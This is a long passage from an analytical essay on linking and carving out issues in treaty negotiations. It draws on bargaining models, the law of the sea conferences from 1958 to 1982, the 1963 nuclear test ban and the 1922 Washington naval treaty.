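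The model covers both mutually beneficial and coercive linkage. In a mutually beneficial trade, B accepts because the package is worth more to it than no deal. In a coercive one, A threatens to hurt B in some other area if B refuses, which lowers B's no-deal payoff until B accepts terms it would otherwise have rejected. The resulting treaties might look the same on paper, but B would have more reason to get out of the coerced one once the threat had passed.

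Sebenius treated the list of issues as something the negotiators could choose. The model shows how adding an issue can make agreement possible. Suppose each government's no-deal payoff of 40 consists of 30 points on the core and 10 on the periphery. If they negotiate over the core alone, A needs 30 of its 80 points, or 37.5% of the issue, and B needs 30 of its 40 points, or 75%. These shares add up to 112.5%, so they can't agree. If they negotiate over the periphery as well, they can reach the deal worth 80 to A and 60 to B.

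Sebenius applied the same analysis to adding and removing parties. He also warned that a larger negotiation can become more complex than anyone intended, cost more to conduct and require more information. The model leaves out these difficulties. They matter in a treaty with dozens of parties, whose delegates may not know their own governments' priorities precisely, let alone everyone else's.

Raiffa was more interested in advising negotiators, and he had seen an East–West negotiation up close. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries set up a research body called the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. It needed a charter that all twelve could accept, which Raiffa recalls took a modest amount of logrolling. The founders agreed that no issue was settled until all of them were, though they had to vote on the institute's location.

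Raiffa's advice for large negotiations follows from the same logic as the model. Suppose two countries are negotiating a hundred issues and divide them among teams for economics, security and so on. If each team brings back a fair compromise on its own issues, the overall result may be poor, because both countries might prefer a deal in which one does well on security and the other on economics. Raiffa thought each team should instead bring back a range of efficient deals, from very good to very bad for its own side, so that the chief negotiator could trade a loss in one area for a gain in another.

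Governments often make such trades difficult for themselves. Raiffa describes an experiment by Mayer, published in 1988, in which one negotiator represented two principals. One cared about money and the other about time. They told him to balance their interests, so he couldn't offer a deal that was excellent on money and slightly disappointing on time, even if it was the best deal for his team as a whole. The principals could have fixed this by having the one who gained compensate the other on a different matter. The Board of Trade and the Admiralty were in a similar position in 1930, since each had its own interests to protect from a contiguous zone.

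Raiffa later summed up one lesson as "differences beget joint gains". He was writing about financial deals, in which the parties may disagree about how likely an outcome is, how much risk to take or how long to wait. Arms negotiators can differ in these ways too. A government that doubts a weapon will work may give it up in return for a small concession from one that fears it will.

### The Panama Canal weights

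Raiffa's book *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) contains an example with real issues. The United States and Panama were negotiating a new treaty on the Panama Canal, which the Americans controlled, and Raiffa gave weights for each side on ten issues. A page at NYU reprints them. They appear here in order of how much more the United States cared than Panama did:

| Issue | United States | Panama | Ratio |
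|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion rights | 14 | 3 | 4.7 |
| US defence rights | 22 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Use rights | 22 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Expansion routes | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Land and water | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Duration | 11 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Compensation | 4 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Jurisdiction | 2 | 7 | 0.3 |
| US military rights | 2 | 7 | 0.3 |
| Defence role of Panama | 2 | 13 | 0.2 |

American priorities were more concentrated than Panama's. Defence and use rights made up 44 of the 100 American points, while no issue was worth more than 15 to Panama. That allowed a trade in which the United States got what it wanted on a few issues and conceded most of the others.

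The NYU page works out such a trade. Each country first wins the issues it values more, which gives the United States 64 points and Panama 53. They tie on land and water, so they divide that issue to make the totals equal. If *p* is the American share, then

64 + 15*p* = 53 + 15(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 2/15. The United States gets about 13% of what it wanted on land and water, Panama gets about 87%, and both end up with 66 points. Halving every issue would have given them 50 each.

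The calculation shows how large the gains from a trade could be, but it is weak evidence of what the two governments could have achieved. It leaves out how each government would have scored without a deal, so it can't show whether 66 points was enough for either of them. It also assumes that the issues are independent, although the value of American defence rights surely depended on how long the treaty would last.

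The NYU page doesn't explain how Raiffa obtained the weights. This matters most for the Panamanian column. If those weights came from American officials or their advisers rather than from Panama's negotiators, the 66 points only measure what the American side thought Panama wanted.

The weights don't explain the course of the talks either. The NYU page dates agreement on a treaty to June 1974, but a chronology at the Ford Library shows that the two sides only began negotiating the major issues that month. By November they had initialled preliminary agreements on defence, operation of the canal and jurisdiction. In June 1975, the House of Representatives voted by 246 to 164 to deny the State Department money for the talks. *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, by Habeeb and Zartman, dates the signing of the new treaty to 1977. The House and the American negotiators would hardly have given the same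 weights, so a single column for "the United States" hides a serious disagreement.

### Settling issues together or one by one

The trade in the model depends on the governments discussing both issues at once. If they discuss only the core, B has no reason to concede, because A can't offer it anything in return. If they halve the core and later halve the periphery, they end up with 50 points each and miss the better deal.

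Fershtman, in *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990), showed that when players settle issues in sequence and disagree about which are most important, the outcome may be inefficient. The players also prefer different agendas, so they have reason to bargain over the agenda itself. The Hague delegates did this when they argued about whether to discuss the zone before the width of territorial waters.

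*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) compares settling all issues as a package with negotiating groups of issues separately, either at the same time or one after another. In its model, each player does best with the package. This is a stronger result than showing that the package is efficient, because a package could increase the total gain and still leave one side worse off.

Other models give less support to packages. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, Inderst let the players choose what to discuss and found that they should usually choose packages, even if the issues are unrelated. But there can be more than one equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone), and in some of these the players wait a long time before agreeing. He also found that the timing of issues affects the result even if the players are extremely patient.

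Lang and Rosenthal (2001), in *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, concluded that in realistic settings it can be sensible to offer terms on only some of the issues. A rule that every offer must cover all the issues can hurt one or both sides, even though a player may benefit from being free to offer a package. Diplomats who insist that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed impose something close to this rule.

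Negotiators must also decide whether to put the agreed parts into effect while they argue about the rest. *The Game of Negotiations* reports disagreement on this. Supporters of acting early point out that a dispute over a few issues can otherwise hold up agreement on many. The thirteen articles left over from The Hague illustrate this risk. Opponents want to keep the agreed issues open so that a party can concede more on one of them to settle a harder one.

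These models are more useful for explaining why a procedure might matter than for helping a government choose one. They mostly describe a few players who know exactly what they want and honor their agreements. Lang and Rosenthal assume perfect information, but real negotiators often hide their priorities.

### Evidence from alliance negotiations

The best statistical evidence on whether linkage helps states agree comes from military alliances. Poast studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 to see whether offering to add an economic issue, such as trade, made agreement more likely.

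The standard database, Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, records only alliances that states formed. Researchers could use it to count how many alliances included trade terms, but not to tell whether those terms made negotiations more likely to succeed. Poast therefore collected original data on failed negotiations and combined the two datasets. He also developed a way to treat a negotiation among several states as one event, because splitting it into pairs would count the same talks several times.

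He then used matching, which compares negotiations that included an economic offer with similar ones that didn't. An offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. If 40 out of 100 talks without an offer had succeeded, for example, about 76 out of 100 similar talks with one would have.

Matching can account only for differences the researcher has measured. A government might have offered trade terms mainly when it badly wanted an alliance, or when it sensed that the talks were going well. Some of the 36 points could then reflect the government's eagerness rather than its offer.

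The effect may also be smaller in arms control. Prospective allies usually share an enemy and want each other to be strong, while the parties to an arms treaty are often each other's main threat. These rivals have more reason to suspect a generous offer, and they need to check that the other side is complying. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) examines whether linkage helps states keep their alliance commitments, but a broken alliance promise is easier to spot than hidden weapons.

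The concessions also differ, because a carve-out or a grant of rights can weaken the limit it is traded for, whereas lower tariffs don't weaken an alliance. Poast's results are good evidence that adding a second issue can help governments agree, but they don't show how often the trade would work when the second issue can undermine the first.

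## When the concession comes late or grows: the law of the sea from 1958 to 1982

In the law of the sea, the second issue did undermine the first. After the Hague conference failed, governments tried again in 1958, in 1960, and from 1973 to 1982 to agree on the width of the territorial sea. Coastal states kept demanding more in return for a limit, and the one they finally accepted was four times as wide as the one Britain had wanted.

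### How claims grew between the conferences

The United States did a lot to start this. On 28 September 1945, President Truman issued two proclamations that, according to the legal history *Origins and Evolution of the Exclusive Economic Zone*, opened the door to wider claims. In one, he claimed the natural resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast. In the other, he announced zones for conserving fish in the nearby high seas, through which ships could still sail freely. Washington consulted twelve governments beforehand and met little protest.

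Other governments then claimed more. Mexico claimed its whole continental shelf a month later. The seabed drops steeply off Chile and Peru, so a claim to the shelf would have given them little. In 1947 they claimed the sea itself out to 200 miles, and in 1952 they repeated the claim in a joint declaration with Ecuador. All three mainly wanted the fish, and they still let foreign ships pass.

Truman's proclamations claimed rights for the United States rather than conceding them to others. But they show how a limited right can become a precedent for a much bigger one, as some delegates at The Hague had feared.

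The Soviet claim to a twelve-mile territorial sea is another example of a limited zone growing into full sovereignty. Arthur Dean, who led the American delegations in 1958 and 1960, pointed out in *The Second Geneva Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Dean, 1960) that the claim rested on a Russian law of 1909, which had only let officials inspect ships for customs purposes. Such growth isn't inevitable. Dean also noted that the United States had kept a twelve-mile customs zone since 1790 without ever turning it into territorial sea.

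### Geneva, 1958: the zone without the limit

Eighty-six states met in Geneva from 24 February to 27 April 1958. The United States arrived determined to keep the three-mile limit. Time's news report *The Three-Mile Limit* gives two of the US reasons. Enemy submarines could hide more easily in wider and therefore deeper territorial seas, and a wider limit would close the channel of high seas through narrow straits such as Gibraltar. Britain moved to six miles, hoping to avoid twelve, and the United States eventually did the same.

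The committee on the territorial sea had thirteen proposals for how wide that sea should be. Canada's had two paragraphs, the first allowing a territorial sea of up to six miles and the second a fishing zone out to twelve. The committee voted on the two paragraphs separately. According to the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1958), it rejected the first by 48 votes to 11 and adopted the second by 37 to 35. At least 26 states must have voted for the fishing zone without voting for the six-mile limit.

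The American proposal combined the same two widths, but let foreign fleets that had regularly fished in the outer six miles keep fishing there. It lost by 38 votes to 36. So in the same committee, within two days of meetings, a six-mile limit won 11 votes on its own and 36 as part of a package. The difference is large, but the comparison isn't exact, because some maritime states may have voted against Canada's paragraph while they waited for the American version, which suited their trawlers better.

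Once a conference votes article by article, a package is no longer *indivisible*, even if most states would have accepted the whole. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 90 states vote under a two-thirds rule, so that a proposal needs 60 votes:

| Group | States | Limit alone | Zone alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime | 30 | For | Against | For |
| Flexible coastal | 40 | Against | For | For |
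| Other coastal | 20 | Against | For | Against |
| Votes in favour | | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The package would pass easily. If the conference votes on the zone and the limit separately, it adopts the zone and rejects the limit, although no state has changed its mind. The flexible coastal states have no reason to vote for a limit they dislike if they can get the zone without it.

The full conference also kept the contiguous zone without agreeing on the width of the territorial sea. It took up both questions on 25 April, and no proposal on width won two-thirds of the vote. The official tallies, given by the Foreign Secretary in UK Parliament's *Law of the Sea Geneva Conference* (1959), were 45 to 33 for the American plan and 39 to 38 for a twelve-mile territorial sea. Bolivia, Cambodia, Ceylon, Ghana, Iran and Malaya voted for both, which suggests that they cared more about agreeing on a width than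 about which width. The conference rejected Canada's fishing zone, and on 27 April it adopted a convention on the territorial sea without specifying the sea's width.

The committee had voted 50 to 18 for a zone in which coastal states could act against violations of their security. The final text dropped security and covered only customs, fiscal, immigration and sanitary rules. This was close to the milder zone that the Foreign Office had in mind when it called the refusal of 1930 a "capital mistake". The maritime powers had now conceded it without getting a limit on the territorial sea in return.

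The maritime powers did get an indirect limit on the width of the territorial sea. The contiguous zone lay outside it and couldn't extend beyond twelve miles from the coast, which implied that the territorial sea couldn't either. But a state that claimed twelve miles gave up nothing by accepting that limit.

The conference also split its work into four conventions, and states could join whichever they liked. The convention on the continental shelf gave coastal states rights over resources, and 57 states had joined it by October 2003, according to the International Law Commission's *Law of the sea*. Only 37 had joined the convention on conserving fish in the high seas.

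Some delegates thought they had only run out of time. Sir Claude Corea of Ceylon told the United Nations' *Sixth Committee, 593rd Meeting* (1958) that almost everyone at Geneva had believed a few more days would settle the width of the territorial sea and the fishing limits. The next conference tested this belief, because it had nearly six weeks to settle just those two questions.

### Geneva, 1960: a higher price

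The 1960 plan from Canada and the United States again offered a territorial sea of up to six miles and a fishing zone out to twelve. The main change was to how long foreign fleets could keep fishing in the outer six miles. The American plan of 1958 had let them stay indefinitely. The new text, *Canada and United States of America* (United Nations, 1960), let them stay for only ten years from 31 October 1960, and only if they had fished there during the five years before 1958.

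The plan received 54 votes to 28, with five abstentions. It fell one vote short of the required two-thirds of votes cast for or against. Its share of those votes had risen from 58% in 1958 to 66%.

Sellars's *Many a Slip* reconstructs how the last votes were lost. India had voted for the American plan in 1958, but in 1960 it wanted coastal states to be able to authorise or refuse the passage of foreign warships. The Western delegations offered prior notice instead. Eisenhower, Macmillan and the Canadian prime minister, Diefenbaker, all wrote to Nehru, who refused to give way. The two sides had little to trade because both cared most about the movement of warships. The maritime powers wanted the narrow limit largely so that their navies could move freely, and India wanted to control that movement.

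Fishing rights were easier to trade. Dean offered several Latin American governments private deals in which the United States would give up its historic fishing rights off their coasts if they supported the plan or abstained. He expected Chile to vote for it and Ecuador to abstain. In the final hours, both governments told their delegates to vote against it.

Brazil, Cuba and Uruguay submitted an amendment, which the sponsors had also helped draft, to give coastal states some preferential fishing rights in the high seas. It passed comfortably, but Japan, which had one of the world's largest long-distance fishing fleets, disliked it so much that it abstained on the plan it had meant to support.

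These changes didn't all matter equally. Under the two-thirds rule, the votes for the plan had to be at least twice the votes against it:

- If Ecuador had abstained as Dean expected, the vote would have been 54 to 27 and the plan would have passed.
- If only Japan had returned to supporting it, the vote would have been 55 to 28 and the plan would still have failed.

So the concession to coastal states did cost the sponsors a vote, but that vote alone didn't cost them the treaty.

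The coastal states had reasons for thinking the old rule unfair. India's defence minister, Krishna Menon, argued that historic fishing rights continued the exploitation of colonial times. The three-mile limit had suited countries with large fleets, and many of the states voting in 1960 had been colonies when those countries settled on it.

### The settlement of 1982

In December 1970 the United Nations General Assembly decided to hold another conference to cover almost every question about the sea, including the width of the territorial sea, straits, fishing, pollution and a new system for mining the deep seabed. The conference met in eleven sessions from 1973 to 1982.

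The conference's rules discouraged voting on substantive matters until the delegates had exhausted all efforts at consensus. According to Sellars, who traces this to 1960, the Western states no longer trusted that they could win votes, so they pushed for consensus and a single package. The coastal states had reason to accept because a treaty that the states with big navies rejected would be worth little. In *World Talks on Sea Law at Geneva* (Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, 1975), a report on the 1975 session, an American delegate said, "The countries with the votes do not have the power".

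By then the two sides' priorities differed more clearly. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted free movement for their ships and navies, wherever the limits were. This was a change for the Soviet Union, which had championed the twelve-mile limit in 1958. Many Latin American and African states wanted control of the fish and minerals out to 200 miles, and some demanded full sovereignty over that area.

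The convention gave each side most of what it valued:

- A state may claim a territorial sea of up to 12 miles.
- In a contiguous zone out to 24 miles, it may enforce its customs, fiscal, immigration and sanitary laws.
- In an *exclusive economic zone* out to 200 miles, it controls fishing, minerals and energy, while other states keep the freedom to sail, fly and lay cables.
- Ships and aircraft have a right of *transit passage* through straits used for international navigation, which the states along the strait may not suspend.

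The right of transit passage was essential to the bargain. The Strait of Gibraltar is 7.75 miles wide at its narrowest, so three-mile limits on both shores left a channel of high seas in the middle, and four-mile limits would have eliminated it. In an ordinary territorial sea, foreign aircraft have no right of passage and submarines must travel on the surface. Transit passage includes aircraft, and the naval powers understand it to include submerged submarines.

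So the maritime powers gave up the narrow territorial sea but kept much of what they had wanted from it. Britain had proposed something similar in 1958, a six-mile limit that would not affect existing rights of passage beyond three miles. Like the Sinai settlement, this separated ownership of an area from what the owner could do there.

The core limit was now a strict rule about straits, and the concession was an enormous area of sea. If the maritime powers had seen their interest this way earlier, they might have reached a deal sooner, and they might have had to offer less than 200 miles.

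### What held the package together

The delegates put all of this into one treaty with 320 articles and nine annexes. They also banned reservations, except where an article permits them. A *reservation* is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change some of the treaty's effects on itself. Without the ban, a coastal state could have joined to gain the economic zone and exempted its straits from transit passage. States may still make declarations explaining how they read the text, but these can't change the treaty's legal effect.

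The package's rules for mining the deep seabed were a serious weakness. Developing countries saw the minerals there as a common inheritance and wanted an international authority to control them. The convention set up such an authority and gave it its own mining company. It also limited production and required private miners to sell the authority their technology. A later conference could amend the mining rules by a three-quarters majority, and the changes would bind even states that had voted against them.

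The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, rejected these terms. At the American delegation's request, the conference voted on the whole text on 30 April 1982 and adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and the Soviet Union abstained.

Adding the seabed to the negotiation probably helped bring in developing countries that gained little from an economic zone, especially those without a coast. But it drove out the United States, the largest naval power. Sebenius's warning that an extra issue can destroy room for agreement applies at least to the American part of the deal.

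In March 1983, Reagan proclaimed a 200-mile American economic zone. He also said that the United States would respect the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea, which he regarded as existing law. Tommy Koh of Singapore, the conference's president, had argued that no state could choose the parts it liked and ignore the rest. Iran had declared that only parties to the convention could claim transit passage.

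Koh had a good point about fairness but no effective way to stop the United States. Even when a treaty requires its parties to accept the whole package, a state that stays out can take only the parts it likes if it can claim them as customary law.

The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, a year after the sixtieth ratification. By then, nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, and its metals looked less valuable than they had in the 1970s. Governments had therefore agreed that July to drop the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and to guarantee the United States a seat on the authority's council. The United States signed this agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on it or on the convention.

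### Why some concessions keep growing

The political scientist James Fearon modeled bargains in which today's concession makes tomorrow's demand harder to resist. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996), two states repeatedly divide a territory. In each period, the first state proposes a division and the second either accepts it or goes to war. The first state's chance of winning that war depends on *x*, the share of the territory it held in the previous period.

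Suppose its chance of winning is simply *x*. The second state then gives up a further slice in each period, equal to

*c*(1 − *δ*)²,

where *c* is the second state's cost of war and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with this one. If war costs as much as one period's enjoyment of all the territory (*c* = 1) and *δ* = 0.9, the slice is 1%. Starting from an even split, the first state takes everything in fifty periods without fighting. Each slice is just too small for the second state to start a war over.

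But concessions don't always lead to more concessions. Suppose that extra territory adds only half as much to military strength, so that the first state's chance of winning is ¼ + *x*/2. With the same values for *c* and *δ*, the first state will end up with 70% of the territory and stop. At that point the second state has a 40% chance of winning a war. The cost of fighting, spread over time, is worth 10% of the territory, so war is worth 30% to the second state, which is what it already holds.

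So a government should ask how much a concession adds to the other side's ability to demand more. Exports of advanced chips, for example, might add a lot. The size of a concession is a poor guide to this effect, because a small island at the mouth of a strait may matter more than a large stretch of empty ocean.

Fearon also found that war can occur when a small transfer causes a sudden jump in power, as when an army gets across a river that had protected its neighbour. Even a small concession is then too dangerous to make. Gibraltar was a milder case, since an extra mile of territorial sea on each shore would have closed the whole channel.

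The underlying difficulty is that a state can't reliably promise not to use strength it will have later. Powell (2006) argues that this also explains preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks while it still can. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* adds that states first have to bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce them. If they expect the agreement to last, they have a stronger reason to keep it, but also a stronger reason to hold out for better terms. This may partly explain why governments argued for decades about rules they expected to be permanent.

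The theory fits the law of the sea only loosely. Coastal states didn't usually threaten war, and they gained legal precedents more than military strength. Their claims also grew partly because industrial fishing fleets were exhausting stocks that small boats could not exhaust, and because oil companies had learned to drill at sea. Coastal states would have wanted wider zones even without Truman's claims.

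### How much risk of erosion to accept

Fearon's argument doesn't imply that a government should refuse every concession that might grow. Take government A from the earlier model, which scores 80 points if it gets the core limit in exchange for the periphery and 40 if there is no deal. Suppose that the concession may later erode the limit, leaving A with only 20 points. If the probability of this is *q*, A's expected payoff is

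80(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 80 − 60*q*.

This is at least 40 if *q* is no more than two-thirds. So A should accept the package even if it thinks erosion is somewhat more likely than not.

The answer depends heavily on what A would score without a deal. A should accept a risk of at most one-third if that score is 60, and up to eleven-twelfths if it is only 25.

Governments can easily misjudge this number if they assume, as Britain seems to have done in 1930, that refusing a concession preserves the status quo. If the limit will probably erode with or without a treaty, the risk of erosion is a weaker reason to refuse the treaty.

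The timing of erosion also matters. Suppose A is certain the limit will eventually fail, but expects it to work for a fraction *t* of the period A cares about. A's average payoff is then 80*t* + 20(1 − *t*), which is at least 40 if *t* is one-third or more. A limit that fails after ten years may be well worth having if A cares about the next twenty. This is less true if even a brief failure would be catastrophic, because the average then understates the danger.

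### Ways to keep a concession bounded

Drafters can reduce the chance that a concession grows, or the damage if it does. The law of the sea contains several ways of doing this:

- Distance caps. The texts of 1958, 1960 and 1982 all gave maximum widths in miles. Other states can check a claim against a number more easily than against a phrase such as "an hour's sailing".
- Closed lists of purposes. The contiguous zone covers customs, fiscal, immigration and sanitary laws, and nothing else. The committee's vote to add security in 1958 shows how much one extra word could have changed the concession.
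- Expiry dates. Foreign fleets would have lost their rights after ten years under the 1960 plan. There the date limited what coastal states were conceding to the fleets, but drafters could put one on any temporary right.
- Review clauses. These let the parties correct a concession that turns out to be larger than they intended. They can also make it grow, as the United States feared when it objected to the amendment rule for seabed mining.
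- Saving clauses, which name the rights that a concession leaves alone. Truman's fisheries proclamation had one for navigation, and so do the rules for the economic zone.

Devices like these limit the strength a state gains, which partly solves the problem of promising not to use that strength later. But they work only if other states notice a violation and are willing to resist it.

### Did the limits on the economic zone hold?

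The distance caps have held fairly well and even reversed some earlier growth in claims. Brazil's case is probably the best evidence that the bargain worked. Brazil claimed a 200-mile territorial sea in 1970 and reduced it to 12 miles in 1993, keeping the rest as an economic zone. It gave up a claim to sovereignty because the convention had secured the resources it mostly wanted.

The limits on the purposes for which coastal states may control their economic zones have held less well. Brazil, India, Malaysia and several other states have declared that foreign navies need their consent to hold exercises in their zones. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its zone. The United States and most other maritime powers reply that states gave coastal governments control over resources there, not over security.

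China and the United States can both find support in the text of the 1982 convention. It preserves the freedoms of navigation and overflight and other lawful uses of the sea related to them. But it also obliges foreign states to have due regard for the coastal state's rights, reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, and requires consent for marine scientific research. China can therefore call a foreign naval survey research, which requires its consent, while the United States can call the same survey a lawful use of the sea.

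In April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for eleven days. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American ship towing sonar equipment about 75 miles from the same island, and forced it to stop. India protested in April 2021 after an American destroyer sailed through India's economic zone near the Lakshadweep islands without asking for consent.

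These incidents show that the concession has grown in some states' view of the law, but only partly in practice. American ships and aircraft have continued to operate in the zones where they met resistance. China disputes this freedom near its own coast but has used it elsewhere. In 2014 one of its intelligence ships watched an American-led naval exercise from inside the American economic zone off Hawaii.

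In the earlier calculation's terms, the maritime powers have lost some of their 80 points but still have far more than 20. They face more dangerous encounters at sea than they expected, and a coastal state with a stronger navy could eventually enforce its reading of the rules.

Courts can't easily settle what the economic zone allows, because the convention lets parties exclude disputes over military activities from compulsory settlement, and China did so in 2006. The United States can't bring a case under a convention it hasn't joined. It probably wouldn't want to, since the naval powers themselves insisted on the military exemption to keep courts from ruling on what their fleets do.

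## Leaving weapons or tests outside the limit, and what moves into the gap

A carve-out is an exemption from a treaty's rules, such as the one in the law of the sea that keeps military disputes out of the courts. Arms negotiators often use carve-outs when they agree on most of a ban but not all of it. Leaving out the disputed part lets them sign the rest. The risk is that states will then shift their weapons programs or tests into the part left out.

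Whether the limit is worth having depends on how much harm moves into the gap. Suppose that each banned act does harm *b*. For each one the limit prevents, states carry out *s* extra acts of the permitted kind, and each of those does harm *f*. The limit reduces total harm if

*b* > *s* × *f*.

Suppose a treaty prevents ten explosions that would each do 10 points of harm, and states carry out ten explosions of a permitted kind instead. If those do 3 points of harm each, the treaty prevents 100 points of harm and leads to 30. If they do 12 points each, it leads to 120, and the world would have been better off without the treaty.

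The comparison is with no treaty, because the parties have usually just failed to agree on a complete ban. *s* should count only activity that the limit caused. States often expand a permitted activity for other reasons, so comparing counts from before and after a treaty can exaggerate the displacement.

### The quarrel over inspections

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout became a political problem. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation probably contributed to one crew member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later American government study that tentatively found that fallout from the decade's tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

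Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

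The three governments stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a full ban. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to prohibit everything except small underground tests, which they would suspend temporarily. They still had to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled both points collapsed.

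Burr and Montford and a chronology in Time show how the two sides' numbers for annual inspections moved:

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Some | 0 |

Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, so at one point the two sides were only a few apart. Splitting the difference would not have settled the dispute, because they also disagreed about how an inspection would work, and the number mattered less than what inspectors might see. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies, so for him the first inspection would do most of the harm. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

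The American demand also rested partly on a mistake. After the Geneva meeting, new American data suggested that the experts had overstated how easy it was to tell tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this suggestion was wrong.

### Dropping the underground tests

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev met the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, in the Kremlin. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection. Khrushchev compared the Western promise not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. But a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspections, and he was ready to sign one. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

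It's hard to say which side conceded. The West had offered a limited ban three times since 1959 and, according to ADST (2016), an American oral history archive, had long favoured it as the alternative to a full one. Khrushchev had refused to consider it until that spring. Both sides gave up a full ban, which the West had wanted with inspections and the Soviet Union without them. This resembles bridging, since the limited ban removed the reason for the quarrel.

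The carve-out also helped Kennedy in Washington. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued that American superiority required tests "in all environments". If they had testified against the treaty, the Senate would probably have rejected it. They accepted it on conditions that covered continued testing and better monitoring. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk's remark that several senators felt let down because they had prepared to fight a full ban and many of their arguments no longer applied.

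Khrushchev also proposed a non-aggression pact between the two alliances and a freeze on military budgets. Harriman and Hailsham gave these ideas little attention, and he signed anyway, which suggests that neither proposal was essential to him.

### What the ban did to testing and fallout

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which reprints data from a Swedish research institute, counts tests by country and year. Its atmospheric column includes the few underwater explosions.

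| | Atmospheric, to 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, to 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 457 | 0 | 136 | 1,199 |

Two-thirds of all the tests these countries ever carried out came after the treaty, which suggests displacement less clearly once the tests are counted by year. The United States had already carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, before the treaty, and it averaged about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. Most of the American move underground therefore probably wasn't a response to the ban.

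The Soviet case is closer to real displacement. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before 1964, then did so about 16 times a year until 1970. It had also averaged about 16 tests a year from 1955 to 1958, so by that measure it replaced atmospheric tests with underground ones almost one for one. It exploded far more bombs in the atmosphere in 1961 and 1962, 136 in total, but those were exceptional years, after a long moratorium and during a crisis over Berlin.

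This hardly mattered for fallout. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric testing peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell below 0.006 in the 1990s, a drop of about 95%. Natural sources give people about 2.4 millisieverts a year, so the dose from testing was small for each person, but everyone on Earth received it. Underground explosions sometimes leaked, and the treaty addressed part of that problem by forbidding any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

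France and China did not join the treaty and conducted another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. Countries that don't join a treaty also leave a gap in it, which its drafters can't define.

The ban did much less to slow the arms race. Underground tests cost more, but weapon designers can learn many of the same things from them, so *f* was nearly as large as *b*. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

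Kennedy had also hoped to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Harriman told Khrushchev that the Americans believed no country could get the bomb without testing in the atmosphere. India, which had joined the treaty, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974.

A government choosing what to leave unrestricted should look for an activity that gives the other side what it wants without causing the harm the government cares about. Underground testing met that standard for a government worried about fallout, but it came close to failing it for two other harms.

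The treaty had another drawback, which the formula leaves out. It mostly eliminated fallout, which was a large part of why the public cared about testing. Khrushchev anticipated this, telling Harriman that a test ban would "only satisfy public opinion" about contamination and that both sides could go on building weapons.

### Battleships, bases and cruisers

The naval powers had tried a similar arrangement forty years earlier. When they met in Washington in November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship race that none of them could comfortably afford. The treaty they signed in February 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

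The Washington limit on capital ships was strict. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes a plan under which the United States would scrap fifteen capital ships it had launched or was building, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. The final text let the United States finish two of them, and the country converted two of the battle cruisers into aircraft carriers.

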